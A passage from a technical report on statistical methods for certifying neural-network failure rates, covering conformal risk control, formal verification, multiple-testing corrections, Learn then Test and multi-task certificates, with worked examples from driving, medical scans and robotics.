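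An assessor can get below that limit by also stating a probability that the system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts might defend such a probability for a simple system with some formal proof of correctness. They contrast this with a system that everyone knows is too complex to be perfect, and a neural network that finds pedestrians is that kind of system.

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests with failures and to a different conclusion, the probability that the failure rate is below a required limit p. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, a stricter target than p. If the test has no failures, the number of cases needed to reach confidence c follows from their theorem:

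n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

For the pedestrian task, take p = 0.1%, ε = 0.01% and c = 95%:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Cases needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the limit is met needs little more than a quarter of the 2,995 cases in the classical test. An assessor who is only 50% confident needs more than 2,995, because the worst-case prior puts the other 50% of the probability just above the limit, where a violation is hardest to detect.

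The table also shows how much of the final claim can come from the prior. When the prior confidence is 94%, the test changes the assessor's confidence by only one percentage point. The prior therefore needs evidence of its own, which is hard to find for a learned task. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification results, the record of similar systems, and simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Such a subsystem may justify confidence that the car rarely crashes, but not that the pedestrian head rarely misses anyone. Using good results on lanes and signs to support a prior for pedestrians requires an argument about how the tasks are related.

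*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce vehicle testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high. Whether it can depends on the target. For a target of one fatality in 10 billion miles, with 90% prior confidence in a rate ten times lower, the formula still requires 8.3 billion miles. At two million miles a week, that would take 80 years instead of 287. Zhao and colleagues also expect some targets to remain infeasible.

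A recent variation allows part of the demonstration to take place after deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases cars in stages. At each stage the method gives a conservative probability of failure-free operation over a limited future period, and safe driving in one stage supports a larger release in the next. The early risk is small because exposure is small, but people on the road during the first stage bear that risk before the evidence from safe driving exists.

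Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another. An assessor who has a cautious probability of success on the next demand can't raise it to the thousandth power to get a cautious probability of success on all of the next thousand. They have to find the worst prior again for the new claim.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

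So far the network has been fixed, and the test either supports the limit or doesn't. But the developer can usually still adjust a detector's score threshold. The pedestrian head scores each candidate box, and the car acts on boxes that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed people and more false alarms. Like a change to the head, moving the threshold doesn't affect lane or sign detection.

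Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing it. The setting λ grows as the detector becomes more cautious, so a larger λ means a lower score threshold and more boxes. The developer takes n labelled cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes the average loss R(λ) on them for each setting. If no single loss can exceed B, the rule picks the smallest λ for which

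(n / (n + 1)) R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The second term treats the next, unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on that next case is then at most α, whatever network produced the scores and whatever the distribution of the images.

If each missed person counts as a loss of 1, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer the second term alone exceeds the limit. With 10,000 cases, the developer may choose the least cautious setting that misses at most nine people.

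The binomial bound would allow only four misses in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The rules differ because they provide different guarantees. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, averaged over the next case and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For the one set they did draw, the resulting miss rate may exceed α.

In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted a network to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, which met the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of the spread is noise from the 781 checking images, but a regulator who wants 95% confidence in the deployed setting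 should still ask for a binomial test of that setting on a further set of cases.

The guarantee holds only if, at the most cautious setting, the loss on every case is at or below α. A detector fails this condition if it proposes no box at all for someone in dark clothing at night, because no threshold will find that person. A detector that puts boxes everywhere meets any limit on misses but keeps the car from ever moving, so the false-alarm requirement has to rule it out.

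The calibration cases and the next case must also be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the developer calibrates in summer and the car drives in winter, the guarantee no longer holds, and the rule does not detect the change.

Like any limit on task risk, the guarantee is an average over inputs. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no method can give it separately for every input without further assumptions. It can hold for groups named in advance, such as children or night scenes, even when the groups overlap. The paper's method trains a second network to estimate how difficult each image is and adjusts the threshold to match. In the paper's polyp example, this marked fewer healthy pixels than a single threshold did. The protection is still approximate, because it covers only the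 kinds of difficulty that the second network has learned to represent.

### Losses that can rise again

The original rule requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Missed pedestrians meet this condition, but many useful measures don't. Suppose a scan-reading network answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a doctor. The developer wants at most 1% errors among the scans it answers. Raising the threshold removes correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers can go up. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when the loss can rise in this way, their rule can fail by an arbitrary amount.

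Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the monotonicity requirement with a stability requirement. If leaving one particular case out of the calibration set when choosing the setting raises the average loss by at most β, the procedure controls the risk at α + β. The developer can restore the original limit, α, by aiming for α − β. For a loss that never rises, the original rule has β = 0, so the old result is a special case.

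For the network that passes on difficult scans, the allowance is

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With the calibration scans ordered by the network's confidence, K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves when one scan is left out, and E[K] is its expected value. With 10,000 scans, an error limit of 1% and an E[K] of 5, the allowance is about 0.1 percentage points. That is tolerable if the network answers nearly every scan. At an error limit of 0.1%, the same allowance would double the permitted error.

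Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the network's confidence ranks cases sensibly, and suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration data. But an estimate is weaker than a bound, and the formula gives a strict guarantee only if E[K] is known. Another version assumes little about the loss beyond that it lies between 0 and 1 and that some setting is completely safe. Its allowance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 cases and 101 candidate thresholds, the allowance is about 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a limit of one in a thousand.

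### Proving a property of one output

Testing establishes what the network does only on the inputs tried, but formal verification can prove a property for a whole region of inputs at once. The verifier starts with a range for each input value and calculates the ranges the outputs can take. If an output's calculated range lies inside the permitted range, the property holds for every input in the region.

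TaxiNet, a research network for guiding an aircraft along a runway, is a convenient example because it has two outputs. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple control rule turns the two estimates into a steering command.

A toy network of the same shape shows how the bounds travel. It has two inputs, a backbone with two units and two heads:

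- Backbone: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Distance head: h₁ + h₂
- Heading head: h₁ − h₂

Let x₁ lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0 and 0.2. Then h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. These ranges apply to both heads, so the verifier calculates them once. Adding h₁ and h₂ gives a distance output between 0.6 and 1.4. If the output must stay below 1.5, this proves that it does for all inputs in these ranges.

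Suppose the heading output must not fall below −0.1. Subtracting the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.6, so this calculation can't prove the property. The property is still true, because both units are positive throughout the region, which makes the heading output equal to 2x₂ and keeps it between 0 and 0.4. The calculation does not account for both units depending on the same inputs. It combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which would require x₁ to be 0.4 and 0.6 at the same time.

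Splitting the region fixes this. If the verifier halves both input ranges and treats the four smaller squares separately, the lowest heading output it calculates is −0.1, which is just enough. Better tools also carry formulas through the network instead of just ranges. The example also shows that one output of a shared network can be easy to prove safe while the other needs more work, even with the same backbone and region.

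Verification can take a lot of computation because some units may be either on or off within the region. The verifier may have to consider both possibilities for each, so 30 such units can mean over a billion combinations. A wider region leaves more units undecided, so a limit on network size means little unless the size of the region is also given. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified allowed only a single pixel to change. A network with a few thousand parameters can be impractical to verify if the region is all possible street scenes.

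No formula describes "every picture with a pedestrian in it", so many proofs cover only small changes to one photograph. For example, a proof may show that the model's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%. Such a proof covers slight sensor noise, but not a second photograph of the same street.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues proved a more useful property for runway guidance, that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre. To state and prove this, they trained a second network to produce runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, and fed those images to the guidance network. The verifier then had to cover only a few input values instead of every pixel. The images were shrunk to 128 grey pixels, and the guarantee extends only to images that the second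 network can produce. It would not cover a skid mark that never appears in those images, for example, so they also measured how well the generated images covered the real ones.

A correct proof about one head can still leave the task risk unknown, because it doesn't establish how often the inputs in use fall inside the region it covers. If the proved property is that small input changes don't change the answer, the network may still be consistently wrong in that region. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the car's computer. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

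By contrast, a test of 2,995 cases with no failures bounds the failure rate over the whole operating distribution, but doesn't rule out failure on any particular input. It therefore can't definitively exclude a specific failure, such as an output that steers the aircraft off the runway from a position near the centreline.

The developer can combine the two methods. They draw 2,995 pedestrian images at random and, for each one, check that the head finds the person and use the verifier to prove that slight noise won't change this. If every image passes both steps, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the same holds for at least 99.9% of pedestrian cases in use. Any proof attempt that times out has to count as a failure, though, so with a large backbone the result may reflect the verifier's limits more than the pedestrian head's.

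## Certifying several tasks from one body of tests

A test of 2,995 cases without a miss gives 95% confidence that one task's miss rate is at most 0.1%. A network that looks for eleven findings in a scan needs eleven such tests, and their results might have to support any of three claims:

- One task, named before the test, meets its limit.
- All eleven tasks meet their limits.
- All eleven published bounds are correct at once.

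Publishing eleven bounds that must all hold requires a correction for the number of tests, as does approving tasks one at a time, but approving the network only if every task passes does not.

### When every task has to pass

Suppose a regulator tests each of a network's eleven tasks at δ = 5% and approves the network only if all eleven pass. If the network misses too many bleeds, the regulator can approve it by mistake only if it passes the bleed test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other ten results can block approval but can't make it more likely. If several tasks break their limits, the network must pass every one of those tests to be wrongly approved. The 5% bound holds even if the tests are dependent.

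Statisticians usually state the rule in terms of p-values. The p-value for a miss count is the probability of seeing that few misses or fewer if the true miss rate were exactly at the limit. A task passes if its p-value is at most δ. All the tasks pass when the largest p-value is at most δ, so the largest can serve as the p-value for the whole network. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) prove this in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* and add that the combined test may be conservative.

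This conservatism can cause good networks to fail certification. If each task has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the whole network has only a 9% chance. Raising that to 80% requires a 98% chance for each task. For tasks that miss 0.05% of cases, half the limit, this takes about 39,500 test cases per task, with up to 29 misses allowed. A single task needed about 19,400 cases for an 80% chance.

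The rule also doesn't cover the bounds that the developer publishes alongside the approval. Suppose all eleven tasks have a true miss rate of 0.05% and the developer tests each on 10,000 cases. Every task meets its limit, so approving this network can't be a mistake. But a task with at most one miss in testing gets a published upper bound below 0.05%, so that bound is wrong. Each task has about a 4% chance of this, so if the tests are independent, at least one of the eleven bounds has a 36% chance of being wrong.

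### Dividing the error budget

If each of eleven bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 11 × 5% = 55%, so all eleven hold with probability at least 45%. That probability is 0.95¹¹, or about 57%, if the bounds fail independently, and 95% if they always fail together. Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021) give the general formulas behind these three figures in *Copula-based Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, using copulas, which are functions that describe how several random quantities depend on one another.

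To have 95% confidence that all eleven bounds hold together, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound an eleventh of the 5% chance of error, or about 0.45%. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the errors are dependent. The correction raises the number of test cases required without a miss from 2,995 to 5,391 per task.

| Claim | δ for each test | Cases per task without a miss |
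|---|---|---|
| One task, named beforehand, meets its limit | 5% | 2,995 |
| All eleven tasks meet their limits | 5% | 2,995 |
| No task approved singly breaks its limit | 0.45% | 5,391 |
| All eleven published bounds are correct | 0.45% | 5,391 |

It is debatable whether tasks approved individually need the correction. Nobody applies one across eleven devices from eleven manufacturers, and a developer could ask for the same treatment. But if all eleven tasks of one network are slightly worse than their limits, the developer has a 43% chance of getting at least one approved when the tests are independent and uncorrected. A regulator who wants to limit the chance of any wrong approval has to divide the allowed error probability among the tasks.

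The shares need not be equal. If scans with one of the findings are scarce, the developer can give that task 3% and each of the other ten 0.2%. That task then needs 3,505 cases, and each of the others needs 6,212. But the developer has to fix the shares before seeing the results.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from medical statistics that recovers some of the statistical power lost by splitting the error budget among individually approved tasks. When a task passes, its share of the budget goes to the tasks that haven't passed yet. With eleven tasks and equal shares of a 5% budget, one pass raises the level for each of the remaining ten from 0.45% to 0.5%. If ten have passed, the last one can be tested at the full 5%. The method applies to yes-or-no decisions about limits fixed in advance, so it doesn't make eleven uncorrected published bounds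 all correct at once.

### Cases labelled for several tasks

A developer can save money by having doctors label each scan for all eleven findings. The saving is largest when testing for false alarms, because a random scan lacks most of the findings and so counts as a false-alarm test for most of the tasks. Somewhat more than 5,391 random scans could replace eleven separate samples totalling 59,301 scans.

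Reusing scans avoids less extra testing for misses, because only scans that show a fracture test the network's ability to find one. Reuse can also bias the sample, since scans that are representative for one task may not be for another. If the developer collected them to test for bleeds, many may come from emergency departments, and the fractures in them may differ from those in other places where the network will be used.

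Testing every task on the same scans also makes the results dependent. If the network tends to miss everything on blurred scans, a sample with unusually few blurred scans makes all eleven miss rates look too low. The eleven bounds then tend to fail together, which moves the chance that all of them hold from 57% towards 95%. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but makes the developer test more cases than necessary. However, the developer can't claim the higher probability without evidence about how the errors depend on one another. Even if the developer proved that the errors were independent, the requirement would fall only from 5,391 cases to 5,368.

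This kind of dependence helps a good network that has to pass every test. If each task has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all eleven pass rises from 9% if the results are independent to 80% if the tasks always pass or fail together.

### Learn then Test

So far the developer has tested a single finished network. Often there are many candidates, because one trained network can run with different score thresholds or with parts of the backbone switched off to save computation. A change to the backbone can affect every task, so the developer can't choose the best backbone setting for each task separately.

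Angelopoulos and colleagues' method for this, also called Learn then Test, starts after training:

1. List the candidate settings.
2. Run every setting on a calibration set.
3. For each setting, compute one p-value per task for the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit, and take the largest.
4. Keep the settings whose largest p-value is small enough, after correcting for the number of settings.
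5. Choose any of the settings that remain.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings kept in step 4 meet all their limits. The developer can therefore use the same calibration data in step 5, for instance to pick the setting with the fewest false alarms. If no setting remains after step 4, the method certifies nothing.

Suppose the driving network has four settings and may miss at most 0.1% of cases on each task. The developer runs each setting on 10,000 cases per task. With δ = 5% and a Bonferroni correction for four settings, a setting's largest p-value across the tasks must be at most 0.0125.

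| Setting | Pedestrians missed | Lanes missed | Signs missed | Largest p-value | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.010 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.067 | No |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.029 | No |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.003 | Yes |

B has the fewest misses in total, but its result on signs rules it out. C would have passed as the only candidate.

The correction depends on the number of settings, not the number of tasks, because each setting has to pass every task. With 100 settings and eleven tasks, the developer divides δ by 100 and needs 7,598 cases per task without a miss. Correcting for the tasks as well would mean dividing δ by 1,100, which would require 9,994 cases per task.

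Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the tests. The developer orders the settings from most to least promising without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be certified only if the first bad one tested passes, which has probability at most δ. In the example, the order A, D, C, B would certify A, D and C, but the order B, A, D, C would certify nothing because B fails.

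In their main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a network that finds, outlines and names objects in photographs. They limited three risks: the share of objects the network missed or misnamed, the mismatch between its outlines and the true ones, and how often its list of possible names left out the right one. They tried 6,250 combinations of three thresholds on 3,000 images and checked the chosen combination on another 2,000. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the images, with δ = 10%.

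They report that the method controlled all three risks, even with the Bonferroni correction, which required a p-value of at most 0.000016. The risk for names came close to its limit. The other two stayed well below theirs, because the rule for choosing among the certified settings put short lists of names first. The limits were far looser than those of a typical safety requirement, at 0.5 for the first two risks. (For names, the paper gives the limit as 0.25 in its figure captions and 0.75 in its text.)

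In another experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the network could reject at most 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and its list of labels for the remaining images could omit the right one at most 1% of the time. Developers of such a system would choose from about a million pairs of thresholds. With 8,000 calibration images and the method that passes error budget between settings, the chosen pair broke a limit in 10% of the trials. This was exactly the δ they had set, so the method used the whole error budget.

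### Pareto Testing

A good testing order is hard to guess when there are thousands of settings. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the calibration data to find one. They estimate each setting's risks on this part, along with anything else the developer wants to minimise, such as the amount of computation. They keep only the settings on the estimated Pareto front and sort them by their largest p-value, from lowest to highest. They then run fixed sequence testing on the rest of the data. The guarantee holds because the data used to choose the order are not used in the tests.

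They tested this on a 12-layer language model that could save computation by dropping words, stopping at an earlier layer, or switching off parts of each layer. Combining these gave 6,480 settings. In one experiment, the model judged how one sentence relates to another. They set limits ranging from 2.5% to 20% on the loss of average accuracy, and a limit of 15% on the loss for the worst of the possible answers, with δ = 10%.

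Under a strict limit on average accuracy, that average determined which settings passed. As the limit loosened, accuracy on the worst answer became the deciding factor. In this report's terms, the answers are subgroups of one task, but the procedure is the same for separate tasks. Over 100 random splits, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by other methods with the same guarantee. A developer compressing a driving network's backbone could use it to find the version that needs the least computation and still meets the limits for pedestrians, lanes and signs.

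Splitting the data leaves less for each step. If the first part is too small, the settings may be ordered poorly, and if the second part is too small, good settings may fail the tests. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the method to several risks in locating sounds and notes that fixed sequence testing works well only if the promising settings come first.

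Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MultiRisk*, found a case where the Pareto front doesn't help. They filter a language model's answers with a series of thresholds. For example, the system might refuse to answer if an "unsafety" score is too high, and otherwise add a warning if an uncertainty score is too high. The average loss from each intervention must stay within a set limit. Every combination of thresholds is then on the Pareto front, so Pareto Testing removes none of them and is equivalent to Learn then Test.

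Joshi and colleagues instead set the thresholds one after another, in order of priority, and avoid the correction for multiple tests. But their guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, covers only the expected losses. Learn then Test guarantees, at a stated confidence level, that the chosen setting meets all its limits, which is closer to what a certificate requires.

### Choosing a model on the test data

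Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, tests them all on the same 2,995 pedestrian cases, and submits one that had no misses. If every network misses exactly 0.1% of pedestrians, each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Sharing the cases makes the results dependent, which may lower this figure, but the developer can't assume it falls to near 5%. Requiring every task to pass doesn't solve the problem, because the developer still has 20 chances to get a network that passes the weakest task by luck.

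Farzaneh and Simeone measured the effect for a model that compresses its input but must keep a minimum amount of information about the answer. They chose the amount of compression on each of 100 calibration sets. Ordinary tuning, which picks the setting that looks best, violated the requirement about 27% of the time. Learn then Test violated it about 7% of the time, within the permitted 10%. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also found that selection without a correction exceeded the limit more often than δ allowed.

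The developer with 20 networks has two valid options. They can divide δ by 20, which raises the requirement to 5,989 cases without a miss, or they can choose a network on one set of cases and certify it on 2,995 fresh ones at the full 5%. Fresh cases are usually better when the developer can get them, because it no longer matters how many networks were tried or how the earlier results were used, for example to decide what to train next. If the finding is rare, there may not be enough cases for two sets.

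The test record should therefore list every network and setting that the developer tried on the certifying data, including those that failed. Without that list, a regulator can't tell whether 2,995 cases without a miss came from one attempt or the best of 20. Updates after release raise the same problem over a longer period.

### Joint prediction regions

Some tasks produce numbers, and the system may need several of them to be right at once. The steering rule for the runway network, for example, uses its estimates of both distance and heading. If each estimate comes with an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, both intervals are guaranteed to be right together at least 90% of the time, but no more than that. A joint prediction region is a set of possible outputs that contains all the true values at once with a stated probability.

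A simple way to build intervals that cover distance and heading jointly is to divide the two errors on each calibration image by their typical sizes and record the larger result. With 999 images, the developer takes the 950th smallest of these results and multiplies it by each error's typical size to get the half-width of each interval. Both intervals then contain the true values for the next image with probability at least 95%, provided that it is exchangeable with the calibration images. The distance and heading errors don't need to be independent of each other.

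*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) sorts the available methods into this family and four others: corrections to separate intervals, copulas, ellipsoids, and estimates of the outputs' joint density. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) describes separate intervals with a correction as simple and quick to compute, while more flexible methods can account for how the outputs vary together. If distance and heading errors usually rise together, for instance, a slanted ellipse can be smaller than a rectangle with the same coverage.

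Two 2026 papers try to make joint regions more precise or more useful. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) produces four nested outputs from a single calibration set, three of them with a valid joint guarantee, and confirms the coverage on 29 real datasets. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels*, avoid setting aside calibration data. An exact version would require retraining the model for every possible output, so they compute a slightly larger region that is certain to contain the exact one. On synthetic data, their regions were smaller than those from the usual method, which does set aside calibration data. Their method applies to kernel models, not to deep networks in general.

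A 95% joint region for distance and heading can be valid but too wide to steer by. Its failures can also all fall on one output, so the distance interval may never be wrong while the heading interval is wrong one time in 20. If the safety requirement allows only one heading error in a thousand, the developer has to set a separate error rate for heading or raise the whole region's coverage to 99.9%.

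## What tests on some tasks say about a task never tested

Every bound so far applies to a tested task. But test cases for a rare task can be hard to get, and people may ask a robot or a language model to do something its developer never thought of. The developer then has results only for other tasks. A network can pass the tests on ten tasks and still fail every case of an eleventh, so results on other tasks are evidence about an untested one only when combined with a premise about how the tasks are related.

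### Premises that link two tasks

A test on one task can also limit the failure rate on an untested task if succeeding at the first requires succeeding at the second. Suppose the driving network outlines each pedestrian, and the car treats every outline as a person. Every missed pedestrian is then also a failed outline, so a 0.1% limit on failed outlines also limits misses to 0.1% on the same mix of images. The outline test doesn't limit misses if separate heads produce the outlines and the detections, because one head can succeed where the other fails.

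Shared parameters give weaker support. If the network reads signs well at dusk, its backbone probably extracts usable features from dark images, which should help the pedestrian head too. Turning this into a limit takes a premise such as

R(pedestrians) ≤ c × R(signs) + h

Here c allows for backbone errors that affect pedestrians more often than signs, and h is the rate of misses unrelated to signs. As with transfer, estimating c and h would require pedestrian tests.

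Some tasks lie on a scale. A robot that safely lifts 4 kg and 6 kg can probably lift 5 kg safely too, provided that the risk changes slowly with weight. If the risk changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per kilogram, then at 5 kg it is at most 0.1 points higher than at 4 kg. But someone has to justify that limit, and some tasks, such as finding bleeds and finding fractures, have no obvious scale in common.

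A developer can avoid such assumptions by drawing the test tasks at random from a defined collection. The results then support a claim about what share of the tasks in that collection the model does well on, no matter how much the tasks differ.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, a practical use of Stein's paradox, estimates the failure rate of a task with little data by combining its own results with those of related tasks. It assumes that the tasks' failure rates come from a common distribution. The spread among the well-tested tasks determines how far the estimate for a poorly tested one moves towards the group average.

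One common version gives the estimate

(a + misses) / (a + b + cases)

The numbers a and b come from the other tasks. Suppose ten findings in a scan have miss rates close to 1%, and fitting the model gives a = 5 and b = 495. An eleventh finding then starts with five misses in 500 imaginary cases.

| Tests of the eleventh finding | 95% upper limit from its own data | Pooled estimate | 95% upper limit from the pooled model |
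|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 miss in 50 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 5 misses in 50 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The pooled figures are a great improvement if the eleventh finding is like the others, but they can hide the difference if it isn't. In the last row, the network missed 10% of the 50 real cases, and those cases alone support a lower limit of 4% on the miss rate. Yet the pooled model puts the upper limit at 2.8%, because its 500 imaginary cases outweigh the 50 real ones.

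The developer could detect this problem by checking the model against the new results. Before the test, the model gave five or more misses in 50 cases a probability of less than one in a thousand, so the result is a strong sign that the finding doesn't belong with the others. The developer can't make this check without cases of the eleventh finding. The limit of 1.8% in the first row comes entirely from the assumption that this finding resembles the rest.

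That assumption is especially doubtful for rare findings. A finding with few test cases often has few training cases too, and the network may use less of its capacity for it. Pooling can help a developer decide which findings to test first, but it is a weak basis for certifying an untested one.

Ten good results are also weak evidence about the collection of tasks they come from. If a developer draws ten tasks at random and the model meets the limit for each, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence only that the model meets the limits for at least 74% of the tasks in the collection.

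### A certificate for randomly drawn tasks

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to a trained policy whose performance on each task is itself uncertain. They treat a task as a whole environment, with its own physics, goal and starting conditions. Their method doesn't depend on how the policy was trained:

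1. Draw n tasks at random from the task distribution, and run the policy m times on each.
2. Compute a lower bound on the policy's average performance on each task, with confidence 1 − β. For tasks that end in success or failure, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound applied to successes.
3. Choose a required performance B, such as a 95% success rate, and count the k tasks whose lower bounds fall below it.
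4. Calculate ε from the theorem below.

With confidence 1 − δ, the policy then meets the requirement on at least a share 1 − ε of all the tasks in the distribution. In the theorem, Bin(n, p) stands for the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p:

P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

K is the number of passing tasks whose lower bounds must be correct. The first term is the probability that at least K bounds are correct. The right side is the probability of finding at most n − K failing tasks in the sample if a share ε of all tasks fail. With 200 tasks, one or two bounds may well be wrong, so requiring all 200 to be correct could make the left side negative and leave the equation without a solution. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the developer try every K and keep the one that gives the smallest ε.

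The limiting case shows how much 200 tasks can establish. Suppose the developer somehow knows each task's performance exactly and all 200 meet the requirement. No bound can be wrong, so the developer can fix K at 200 beforehand and doesn't need to divide δ. At 99% confidence the equation becomes

0.01 = (1 − ε)²⁰⁰

which gives 1 − ε = 0.977. At least 97.7% of the tasks meet the requirement. This is the zero-failure rule again, with whole tasks in place of test cases.

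In practice, the developer has to estimate performance from a limited number of runs, which weakens the result. Schnitzer and colleagues set δ to 1% and β to one in 10,000. For success-or-failure tasks, the best certificates possible at their sample sizes follow from the theorem:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Highest success rate that can be certified for one task | Share of tasks certified if all of them pass |
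|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91.2% | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 97.0% | 88% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 93% |

Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are not enough to certify a success rate of 99.9% at this confidence. Certification would take 9,206 runs without a failure on each task, or about 1.84 million runs for 200 tasks. That many runs may be easy in a simulator, but a physical robot that needs a minute per run would have to work nonstop for three and a half years.

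Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments. In a small grid world, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges, and the chance of slipping varies by task. They used 200 tasks in this environment, with 1,000 runs each. In Cheetah and Walker, a simulated body has to move, and its mass and size vary from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the standard values. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1,000. In Zones, a robot receives instructions to reach some coloured areas in a certain order while avoiding others. In the last three environments, they tried all three sample sizes in the table.

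They repeated the sampling ten times for each setting and compared the average certificate with results from 10 million runs per environment. The certified share of tasks stayed below the measured share in every case, as it should. The two were closest where the policy met the requirement on most tasks. An earlier method, which first builds a model of the environment, gave looser bounds from the same data in the grid world and did even worse on a larger grid. Ten repetitions are too few to confirm a 1% error rate, so that part of the guarantee relies on the proof.

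### The tasks that fail

In the limiting case, up to 2.3% of the tasks may fall short, and the certificate doesn't identify them. Suppose a warehouse robot has a thousand equally common tasks, one of which is to stop when a person steps in front of it. The robot could fail that task every time and still have a valid certificate. Two hundred random draws would have an 82% chance of missing the task.

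The certificate does cover a named task that makes up more than 2.3% of the distribution, because failing that task alone would exceed the permitted share of failures. But the chance that 200 draws miss such a task is less than 1%, so the developer would almost certainly have tested it anyway. The certificate therefore can't replace a test of a particular critical task. It is more useful to someone who sends a robot to many warehouses and wants to know how many the robot is likely to serve well.

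The random draw is also hard to arrange outside a simulator. Developers of driving systems don't draw the pedestrian, lane and sign tasks at random from a collection of possible tasks. The developer of a language model could draw requests from its logs, but next year's users may ask for other things. Schnitzer and colleagues leave for future work such changes in the task distribution, including the move from simulation to the real world.

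They distinguish average performance on a new task from the outcome of a single run. A 99% success rate in a new warehouse may be good enough for a robot that moves boxes, while one bad decision about a patient may be unacceptable. A certificate for single runs requires a new task for every run, because repeated runs on one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. The earlier limit of one failure in a thousand at 95% confidence would therefore require 2,995 tasks with one run each.

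### Why safe behaviour carries over less well

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the relationship between a task and the right way to do it can be more complicated when the task must be done safely. When it is, a model that learns from a few tasks has more trouble working out how to do a new task safely than how to do it without regard to safety.

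Their theory concerns a linear control system:

next state = A × state + B × control + D × disturbance

A task is a matrix Q that determines how costly each departure from rest is, and another matrix, R, determines the cost of control. For each Q there is a best controller when safety is ignored. There is also a safe controller, which gives the best result under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Slutzky and colleagues compare the Lipschitz constants of the two rules that turn a task into its controller. A rule's Lipschitz constant is the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of change in its input. They prove that, under certain conditions,

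Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(ordinary)

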